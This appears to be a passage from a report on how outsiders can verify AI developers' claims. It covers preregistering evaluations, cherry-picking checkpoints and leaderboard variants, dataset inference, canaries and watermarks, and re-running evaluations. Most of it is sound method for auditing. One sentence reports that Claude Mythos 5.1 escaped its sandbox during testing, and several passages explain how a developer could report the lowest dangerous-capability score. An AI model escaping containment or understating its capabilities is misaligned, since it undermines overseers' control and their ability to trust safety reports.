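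In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) got better results by having models split each outcome into parts, such as the measurement, the cutoff and the time, and then compare most of them part by part. In 150 trials, their system found 96% of the outcomes that had disappeared since registration and 98% of those that researchers had added. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. The human raters saw a model's answers while making their own judgements, which may have made the system look more accurate than it is. But today's models are considerably stronger than the ones the system used.

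Neither system can determine whether a change was justified. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool for comparing registrations with published papers. The tool finds the relevant passages in both documents and shows them to the user, who decides whether the change was justified.

At these prices, an outsider could compare every large AI developer's test plans with its system cards for less than the cost of a lunch, if the developers published the plans.

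### Trials with no results at all

A registry also shows when the results of a whole trial are missing. The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it sent letters of noncompliance to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). But it has fined nobody for failing to report results in the last five years (RAPS, *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*).

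Trial results often appear late, even for approved drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took an average of more than the permitted year to appear.

Public pressure may improve compliance. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials by sponsor and by the number of days overdue. UAEM, a campaign group, used the site's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records, and reports in its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* that their compliance rose. Sponsors with poor records have the most room to improve, so the campaign may not have caused all of the rise.

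The FDA could calculate its 29.6% figure only because it knew how many trials there were. AI developers usually don't name their tests until they publish the results, so nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for AI.

### Late and vague entries

Researchers who register a trial after seeing its results can list whichever outcome worked as the one they planned to measure. Outsiders can often catch this by comparing the registration date with the trial's start date. Several researchers who replied to Goldacre and colleagues thought it was enough to choose the outcomes before the analysis, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell when that choice was made.

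Vague entries are a bigger problem, because researchers can register early and still commit to very little. Ying and colleagues found that only 12.8% of outcomes were fully defined at registration, compared with 74.5% in the latest versions. Researchers had filled in many of the details after the trial began. The researchers in one trial of spinal arthritis drugs promised in their entry to report the share of patients with "no radiographic progression" (no worsening on X-rays) on a named scale after 104 weeks. They did not say what score would count as no progression, so they could have chosen it after seeing the data.

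An AI developer would have to register the version of the test, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the threshold for judging the result. A plan that said only "We will test the model's cyber capabilities" would let the developer choose all of these after seeing the results.

### Twenty tests planned, twelve reported

Suppose the invented developer had registered twenty dangerous-capability tests before claiming, in (d), that it ran twelve and all the results fell below the threshold. A reader with the registry entry could identify the eight missing tests and ask about each one. The developer might have cancelled them, not finished them, or left them out because it disliked the results. The registry can't show which, but the developer would have to give a reason, and its own staff would know if the reason was false.

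Registration would also stop the developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results. If the model solved 24 of the break-in exercises, the developer could not quietly raise the threshold from 22 to 26, because the dated entry would still show 22. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. A registered threshold would have answered that question.

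Many people know when a clinical trial starts, because it involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee. An AI developer, however, can run the break-in exercises privately in an afternoon and register them afterwards only if it likes the result. One remedy is to register the plan before training ends, when nobody can yet have tested the finished model. Outsiders would then also need a reliable date for the training run, and some of the tests might be out of date by release. Another remedy is to use tests that the developer cannot see in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access, mainly because models outgrow public tests. Controlled access would also stop developers from trying those tests privately first.

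### The best of ten

Developers can mislead readers with a single test if they run it on several versions of a model. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they can release any of them. Suppose ten checkpoints would each average 70% on a test over many runs, but scores from single runs vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs the test once on each checkpoint and publishes the highest score.

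For ten draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore average 70 + 1.54 × 2, or about 73.1%, although no checkpoint is better than 70%. The exaggeration grows with the number of checkpoints, but more and more slowly:

| Checkpoints tested | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
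| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

If the 71.5% in claim (a) was the best of ten such scores, the same model would score about 68.4% on average on a fresh test. Real checkpoints differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one is probably better than most, and only part of its lead is luck.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, the lowest score makes a model look safest. If luck moves the number of break-in exercises solved by about three either way, the lowest of ten runs will average four or five below the model's usual result. A developer could then disclose a score of 14 for a model that usually solves 18 or 19.

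None of the checks on forms and figures would catch this selection, because the published score is a real test result. Readers need to know how many scores the developer chose from, unless the developer picks a checkpoint with one set of questions and publishes its score on another.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A 2025 dispute about the website Chatbot Arena shows this kind of selection in practice. Visitors to the site type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

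In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and counted unreleased models competing under invented names. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many variants this way and publish a score only for the one it released. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

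To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference in their scores was only noise. That is correct, but a developer that may enter several copies and keep the highest score benefits from this noise.

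The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains from testing several variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, and their paper gives two different results, about 50 points from testing 20 variants and about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

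The arithmetic in the previous section explains most of the gap. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a spread of about 5 points, which is close to what luck alone would produce after 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies 65. Spreads that large must come mostly from real differences between the variants. LMArena does not object to developers finding their best model this way, and new votes correct for luck.

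New votes cannot correct for a variant designed to please voters. In April 2025, the site said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that people could download.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site, now called Arena, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena does only part of this. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score at the end. This works much like a registry. But developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they choose. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until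 enough new votes arrive, but the policy does not require anyone to publish the number of variants tested.

### Proposals for registering AI tests

Several groups of researchers now want AI developers to register tests in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom testers have without registration. Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Varying the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

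Researchers using Vaccaro's template are asked to give the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. They are also asked how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and although they can lie about this, the false answer would be on record.

For dangerous-capability tests, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives full credit only if a developer states whether it registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* goes further, proposing that developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, their sampling method and their decision criteria before deciding on release. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of the team work at the EU's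 AI Office.

Hardly anyone registers plans for AI tests in advance yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI tests, includes a question about whether a benchmark's makers registered its design before building it. According to a funding page for a small software project, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the answer was blank for all 635 benchmarks that the scheme's creators examined. Registering a test before running it on a particular model is a separate step, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require it.

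Some plans would have to stay secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. A developer could instead publish a hash of the plan, a short code that software computes from the file. Changing one word of the plan would change the code, so when the developer later shows the plan to a regulator, the regulator can confirm that it is the original. But a developer could publish hashes of fifty plans and reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, a registry would need to list every hash under the developer's name and require the developer to produce the plan behind each one by a set date.

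### Whether AI testing changes too fast

The main objection is that AI testing is exploratory. Developers change their tests in response to results, sometimes every week. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* similarly argues that fixing the type of predictive model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is simply to find what works.

Developers could register only the tests they will use to justify a release, such as the twelve in claim (d), and leave out those they run daily during training. They run the release tests at a fairly predictable time and have to choose a threshold for them anyway.

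Developers can also register how the plan will change. Vaccaro suggests rules such as moving to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right. With such a rule, a developer could retire a benchmark that had become too easy, and readers would know it wasn't hiding a bad score. That would have helped with Anthropic's cards, where several benchmarks disappeared between June and September. Developers can declare unforeseen changes and give reasons for them, as medical researchers should under CONSORT.

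Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying until they get the result they want. She is right, but cheap experiments also make the rule easier to evade, since a developer can secretly run the whole plan before registering it. Registration will therefore constrain developers most on tests that are expensive, that outsiders help to run, or that use questions the developer has not seen.

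Developers that register their test plans can still report surprises in the system card. Nobody planned a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 would escape its sandbox, and Anthropic could report the escape as an unplanned finding whether or not it had registered any plans. Readers would learn from that label that the company found the problem by chance and that a planned test for it should come next.

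## Testing claims about training data with dataset inference

A registry can record a developer's test plans, but it doesn't help verify claim (c), that the training data did not include news archive X. The archive's publisher can't see the training data, but if the model is open to the public, the publisher can give it articles from the archive and look for signs that it was trained on them.

### Testing one text at a time

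Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied it in classifiers, which sort records into categories, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second program to distinguish a classifier's responses to its training records from its responses to new ones, and showed that models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable to this attack. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone has been in hospital.

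For language models, the usual signal is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 10% each, it is 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

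Some texts, such as standard software licences, are so easy to predict that a model may do well on a particular copy without having been trained on it. Researchers therefore adjust the loss, for example by comparing it with another model's loss on the same text, or with how far a file-compression program can shrink the text. A method called Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

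*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five such methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a separate test portion, so the researchers knew which texts the models had seen. They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across the whole Pile, the five methods scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on the largest model. Computer code from GitHub was the only kind of text on which any method exceeded 0.6.

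Duan and colleagues attribute these poor results partly to how developers train language models. The training set is enormous and the model usually goes through it about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. The methods did better on models that had gone through the same data several times. Unseen texts also share a lot of wording with training texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training set, as did 41% of those in the unseen biomedical papers.

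More recent results are no better. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that a Pythia model had processed by a certain point in training with texts it processed later. On a cleaned version of the Pile, no method had an AUC significantly above 0.5 for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are very small by today's standards. Duan and colleagues found that the methods worked slightly better on larger models, but larger models also tend to have more training data, which makes each text harder to detect. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger in the big developers' models.

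Membership inference methods can misclassify near-copies of training data as either seen or unseen. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, the methods confidently labelled the results as unseen. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that methods also wrongly flag unseen items that closely resemble a training item. In their hypothetical case, an auditor tells a court that a company trained on sensitive records, and the company can discredit the auditor by showing how often the test wrongly flags similar records.

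### Pooling many weak signals

Dataset inference is a statistical test that pools weak signals from many items to find out whether a developer trained on a whole dataset. An AUC of 0.52 is too weak to judge one article, but it may be enough for thousands, just as thousands of tosses can show that a coin lands heads 52% of the time.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, worked out a procedure for language models. The publisher supplies two sets of articles. The suspect set contains published articles that the developer may have used. The held-out set contains comparable articles that the developer cannot have used, such as ones that never left the newsroom. A neutral party, such as an expert working for a court, divides each set in half and takes four steps:

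1. Score each article. The expert runs it through the model and calculates 52 membership scores, many of them variations on the same few ideas.
2. Learn weights. Using the first half of each set, the expert fits a linear regression that predicts from the 52 scores whether an article is suspect (0) or held out (1). The most useful scores get the largest weights.
3. Compare the sets. The expert applies those weights to the second halves, which gives every article a single number, and takes the average for each set.
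4. Run a t-test. This compares the gap between the two averages with the gap that chance alone would produce. If the suspect articles are closer to 0 than chance can explain, the expert concludes that the developer trained on them.

The weights are necessary because no single score works on every kind of text. One score, the change in loss when words are swapped for synonyms, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The expert tests the second halves because a regression on 52 scores can always find some pattern, even a meaningless one, in the articles used to fit it.

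The result is a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the developer did not use the data. Maini and colleagues ran the procedure on ten random splits and combined the p-values cautiously:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten splits that each give 0.01 therefore combine to about 0.096, just under the threshold of 0.1 that the team used.

The test correctly identified all 20 parts of the Pile as training data for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 1,000 items from each set. It gave no false alarms when both sets came from unseen text. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 items, and many p-values were 10⁻³⁰ or lower.

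These results look almost too strong, because with 1,000 items in each group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires an AUC of about 0.64, which is higher than any single score that Duan and colleagues measured outside GitHub. Combining 52 scores may explain some of the difference. The training and unseen portions of the Pile may also differ in some other way, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes this as a known problem for some parts of the dataset. The check for false alarms was less likely to detect a small difference, because it used only 500 items in each group.

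The test also requires the model's loss on each text. Many commercial models return only their answers, so the publisher would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

### Testing for archive X

Suppose the invented developer did train on archive X, and the combined score separates a suspect article from a held-out one with an AUC of 0.52. The effect size d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores:

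d = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 1.414 × 0.050 ≈ 0.07

Here z(0.52) is the point on a standard bell curve that has 52% of the area to its left. With n articles in each group, the expected result of the t-test is:

t ≈ d × √(n / 2)

| Articles tested in each group | Expected t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 0.0002 |

The actual t will typically fall within about 1 of its expected value. So with 1,000 articles in each group, the publisher would miss the usual threshold of p < 0.05 slightly more than half the time, even though the developer used the archive.

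The result for 5,000 articles looks conclusive, and for a publisher that tested one model for one archive, it would be strong evidence. But suppose a regulator tests the model for 1,000 archives. Even if the developer used none of them, about 50 will give a p-value below 0.05, and there is an 18% chance that at least one will reach 0.0002. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

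0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005

The p-value for archive X is four times the passing threshold. The regulator would need a little over 6,000 articles in each group to expect a pass, plus a similar number for learning the weights. Few publishers have 12,000 unpublished articles. Cutting each article into paragraphs wouldn't help much, because paragraphs from the same article resemble each other and aren't independent evidence.

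The correction can matter even if each publisher tests only its own archive. If 1,000 publishers run the test and only the one with the lowest p-value goes to court, the judge sees an impressive result without learning about the other 999. Publishers, like AI developers, could avoid this problem by registering their tests in advance.

### Detecting the date instead of the data

A t-test can show that two sets of articles differ, but not why. If the publisher takes its suspect articles from 2022 and its held-out articles from this year, the two sets will mention different people and events, and the model may predict the older ones better even if the developer didn't train on them.

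In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how badly this had distorted earlier research. They tried to separate the training items from the others in eight collections that researchers used to measure membership inference, without using the model. Their simple classifiers, which looked for dates or telltale words, beat the best published method on all eight. The table gives three examples.

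| Collection | How the two groups differ | False-alarm rate | Training items found by the best published method | Found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Articles from before 2017 and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Added to the site before and after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers | Posted in February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

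The Gutenberg books in both groups dated from 1850 to 1910, so their language should have matched, but the classifier used details in the notes that the website adds to the start of each book. The website had changed these notes, including a link that once ended in ".htm" and later ended in ".html". Text written only a month apart can also differ. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March, or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference with a March deadline.

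Maini and colleagues demonstrated the same problem by replacing the older Wikipedia articles in WikiMIA with ones that the Pythia models had not been trained on, so that neither group contained training text. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

For archive X, even a slight mismatch between the two sets would overwhelm the real signal. If a difference in dates separates them with an AUC of only 0.55, then d is about 0.18, and 1,000 articles in each set give a t of about 4. That passes the corrected threshold for 1,000 archives even if the developer used none of the articles, and adding more articles makes the false result look stronger.

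The publisher should therefore first give both sets to a classifier that has no access to the model. If the classifier can tell them apart, the publisher needs more closely matched sets. It could pick articles from just before and just after the model's knowledge cutoff, but this weakens the test. The developer may have collected the archive a year before the cutoff, so the articles from just before the cutoff would be missing from the training data even though thousands of older ones were in it.

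### Unpublished drafts and *Harry Potter*

Maini and colleagues suggest using drafts as the held-out set. A draft has the same author, subject and date as the published version, and if it stayed private, the developer cannot have trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise two objections in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A published article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it more easily even without having trained on it. Other people also quote and write about an article once it is public. To illustrate this second objection, the paper imagines that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, its model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability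 than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about the books. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

This objection applies especially to news, because outlets repeat each other's stories within hours. The hypothetical developer could respond to a positive test by saying that it never used archive X and that its model learned the wording from websites that quote the archive.

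Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot give reliable evidence about the training data of commercial models. They argue that measuring how often a test gives false alarms requires knowing how this particular model would behave if the developer had left the archive out. That means training the model again without the archive, which is far too expensive even for someone who has the rest of the data.

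This standard requires proof, which a publisher may not need. Shen and colleagues note that a US district court has allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use. A carefully matched test could help persuade a judge to order such an inspection, even if it would be weak evidence for deciding the case.

### Writing a matched set

Another option is to create a held-out set. Braun gives the example of GSM1k, a set of mathematics problems commissioned to match an older set, GSM8K. Its makers matched the two on how many people could solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. If a model does much better on the old problems, its developer probably trained it on them.

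News articles are much harder to match than arithmetic. A publisher could have a language model write imitation articles cheaply, but machine-made text may have telltale features. Das and colleagues found such features in a collection of image captions whose makers used translation software to produce the unseen captions. Certain characters, including some Russian letters, were more common in the real training captions because the software rarely or never produced them. A classifier using these differences found 8.9% of the training items at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best method that used the model.

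If the two sets can't match perfectly, a tester can try to measure the mismatch and subtract it. Braun tried this in August 2026 by training a classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The method estimates how well the classifier would do from differences in wording alone and counts only performance beyond that. It worked in simulations, but on real Pythia models the estimate of the mismatch was so uncertain that it obscured the signal. Allowing for this uncertainty raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Even when a model's makers had deliberately trained it on test questions, the method did not detect this training.

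Braun was looking for benchmark questions in training data. Their presence would also affect claim (a), because a model trained on the 198 questions and their answers may get an inflated score. Dataset inference has little chance of detecting them, because with an AUC of 0.52 and 198 items in each group, the expected t is only 0.7. Braun describes a better method, devised by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, that needs no held-out set. It checks whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary, its probability should be higher only if the developer trained the model on the file. But the method misses questions that entered the training data separately or reworded, and it wouldn't suit a news archive, whose order is not arbitrary.

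### Canaries

The publisher can avoid the matching problem by planting a canary, a random string that appears nowhere else, in its articles before publishing them. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the canary in a web page's code, where software that collects pages will pick it up but readers won't see it.

Suppose the publisher of archive X draws one code at random from a list of 100,000 and hides it in its pages. After the model's release, an expert measures the model's loss on all 100,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on those pages, the model has no reason to favour the real code, which is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance of a false alarm is therefore simple to work out:

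chance that the real code ranks in the top k ≤ k / 100,000

If the real code ranks first, the p-value is 0.00001, which is below the corrected threshold for 1,000 archives. Nobody needs to retrain the model or find matching articles. But the publisher must show that it chose the code at random and in advance, which it could do by giving the list and the code to a third party before publication.

Canaries only work in articles that the publisher has yet to release. They can also fail without the publisher knowing. A developer that cleans its data may strip out hidden text and random-looking strings, and a model may not learn a code that appears only a few times in the data. If the real code ranks 40,000th, the developer may still have trained on every article in the archive.

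### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the signal through the wording of a text, which makes the signal harder to filter out. *LexiMark*, a method by German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), replaces the rarest words in each sentence with even rarer synonyms. For example, "quick", "jumps" and "lazy" might become "speedy", "leaps" and "sluggish". Unusual words tend to leave a stronger trace in a model, so the usual membership tests work better on the altered text.

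On excerpts from books, the watermark raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.95 for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. In a similar test on a Llama model, six watermarked excerpts from each group were enough to bring the average p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 without the watermark. The gains were smaller on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles, where the AUC for the same Pythia model rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

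These numbers are probably much higher than a publisher would get in practice. German and colleagues trained finished models further on the watermarked text. Even without a watermark, they got AUCs well above the roughly 0.5 that other researchers find for text from a model's original training. An archive mixed into 15 trillion tokens would be much harder to detect. Their test also compares suspect texts with watermarked texts that the developer cannot have used, so the publisher still needs a matched held-out set.

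Someone who knows about the watermark can remove it by replacing rare words with common ones, although German and colleagues found that this made the resulting model worse. Newspapers would also object to having their wording changed. German and colleagues warn that changing "discussed" to "argued" could make a board meeting sound like a quarrel, and no editor could allow software to alter quotations.

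Other watermarks slightly increase how often certain randomly chosen words appear in a text. A model trained on such text may overuse the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this overuse is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. For the invented developer, 5% would be 750 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

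Most of these tests rely on the model's loss, which many companies don't reveal. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, found a way to do without it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on their own data. Their method, CatShift, uses this service as follows:

1. Ask the model to complete some articles from the suspect set.
2. Fine-tune the model on other articles from the same set.
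3. Ask for the same completions again and measure how much they have changed.
4. Do the same with a held-out set and compare the changes.

If the developer trained the model on the archive, fine-tuning on it should revive what the model had learned and change its answers more than if the archive were new to it. CatShift, which uses this method, detected 15 of the 22 parts of the Pile in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on that dataset, and gave no false alarms. A test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost about $156 per dataset.

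In their GPT-3.5 test, Xiong and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00006 for books that OpenAI's models had probably trained on and 0.711 for newer books. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the newer books all date from 2023 or later and CatShift may have detected their age. The books came from BookMIA, one of the eight collections in which Das and colleagues had told likely training data from other text without using any model.

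The developer also controls the service that the test depends on. Xiong and colleagues found that adding enough random noise to the model's answers to defeat the test also made the model much worse. A developer could more easily block the test by no longer offering fine-tuning. A publisher that runs the test has to upload its held-out set of unpublished articles to the company it suspects, so it may not be able to reuse that set to test the company's next model.

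### When a model recites an article

A judge would probably be most persuaded by seeing a model continue an article word for word from its opening lines. Publishers and authors have used such output in lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues accept it as sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable, because a model would almost never produce it by chance.

Shorter passages are less reliable. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a language model and found 50-token passages in its training data that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

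Most of these cases have ordinary explanations. The data still contained near-copies of some passages, and others followed a pattern that a model could work out, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that shared shorter runs of words with the passages, only about 1% of the cases remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, notes that many of the memorised passages were copyright notices and other boilerplate. But if a model recites 500 words of original reporting, its training data almost certainly contained that text or something very close to it, though not necessarily from the publisher's own site.

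Liu and colleagues also caused this deliberately by fine-tuning models on specially built data, such as overlapping fragments of a target text, until the models could complete the whole text even though it never appeared in the data in one piece. A developer could do the same with archive X, search its data for complete articles, find none and report that the archive was not included.

Such a developer could defend claim (c) by pointing to its own definition of a match, and developers define matches differently. To check whether benchmark questions had leaked into their training data, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Requiring only a short match catches more paraphrases but also flags common phrases. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single length would work.

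### Why nobody can test for a complete list

Suppose the developer goes further and publishes a list of 40 datasets, in more detail than the EU's training-data template requires. It actually used 38 of them, along with 12 that it left off. Two measures describe how accurate the list is:

- Precision is the share of listed datasets that the developer really used: 38 / 40 = 95%.
- Recall is the share of used datasets that the list includes: 38 / 50 = 76%.

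In principle, outsiders can investigate precision by taking each listed dataset, finding comparable text that the developer didn't use, and seeing whether the model predicts the listed text better. But developers have little reason to list data they didn't use, so most of these checks would catch only careless mistakes.

Copyright holders worry about low recall, which is much harder to detect because an outsider has to know which data to test for. The publisher of archive X can test for its own articles, but nobody will test for a private collection of emails that only the developer and the seller know about. A regulator could test 1,000 archives and still miss all 12, and testing each extra archive would raise the standard of evidence for the rest.

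A negative result is also weak evidence that the developer left an archive out. In the example with 1,000 articles, when the developer had used the archive, the test missed it about half the time. The developer may also have filtered out the canary or used only part of the archive. Testing more articles would reduce misses, but a dataset that makes up a tiny share of the training data may leave a trace too faint to detect with any practical number of articles.

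The publisher of archive X might therefore show that claim (c) is false, most convincingly with a canary or a long passage that the model recites, but nobody can confirm from the model's behaviour that the claim is true. An honest developer that wants others to believe the claim has to let someone examine the training data or provide a cryptographic proof of what data the model was trained on.

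## Re-running a developer's reported evaluations

A test score is easier to check than a claim about training data, because anyone with access to the model can give it the same test. Suppose an outsider repeats the 198-question test in claim (a) and the model scores 60% instead of the reported 71.5%. The developer may have misreported the score, but it may also have run the test differently or used another version of the model.

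### What a disclosure has to state

To repeat the test exactly, the outsider would need the following details. The entries are invented.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 1.0, with the safeguards that customers get |
| Questions | All 198, from the test's second edition |
| Prompt | The full text, including how to lay out the answer |
| Temperature | 1.0 |
| Harness and tools | No tools, and a fresh conversation for each question |
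| Computing effort per question | "High" setting, up to 32,000 tokens |
| Number of attempts | One answer per question, averaged over two full runs |
| Grading | Software reads the chosen letter, and an unreadable answer counts as wrong |

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and controls its memory.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, reports that switching the harness can change scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grading also affects scores. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions, Epoch AI recorded scores of 13 to 15% for three older models. Guessing would give 25%, but these models often failed to format their answers as required.

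Even the hardware can affect the score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, between the test machines with the most and least resources.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. A model that solves a hard problem on one attempt in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

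Developers often leave out details that outsiders need to re-run their evaluations. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that two Stanford researchers said the GPT-6 Astra system card "doesn't even include the number of test items" for OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

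### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at other games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them.

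| Model | Games | Official harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games. Comparing OpenAI's 38.3% with the official 7.8% would exaggerate the effect of the settings, because the two scores come from different games. On the public games alone, the settings nearly tripled the score.

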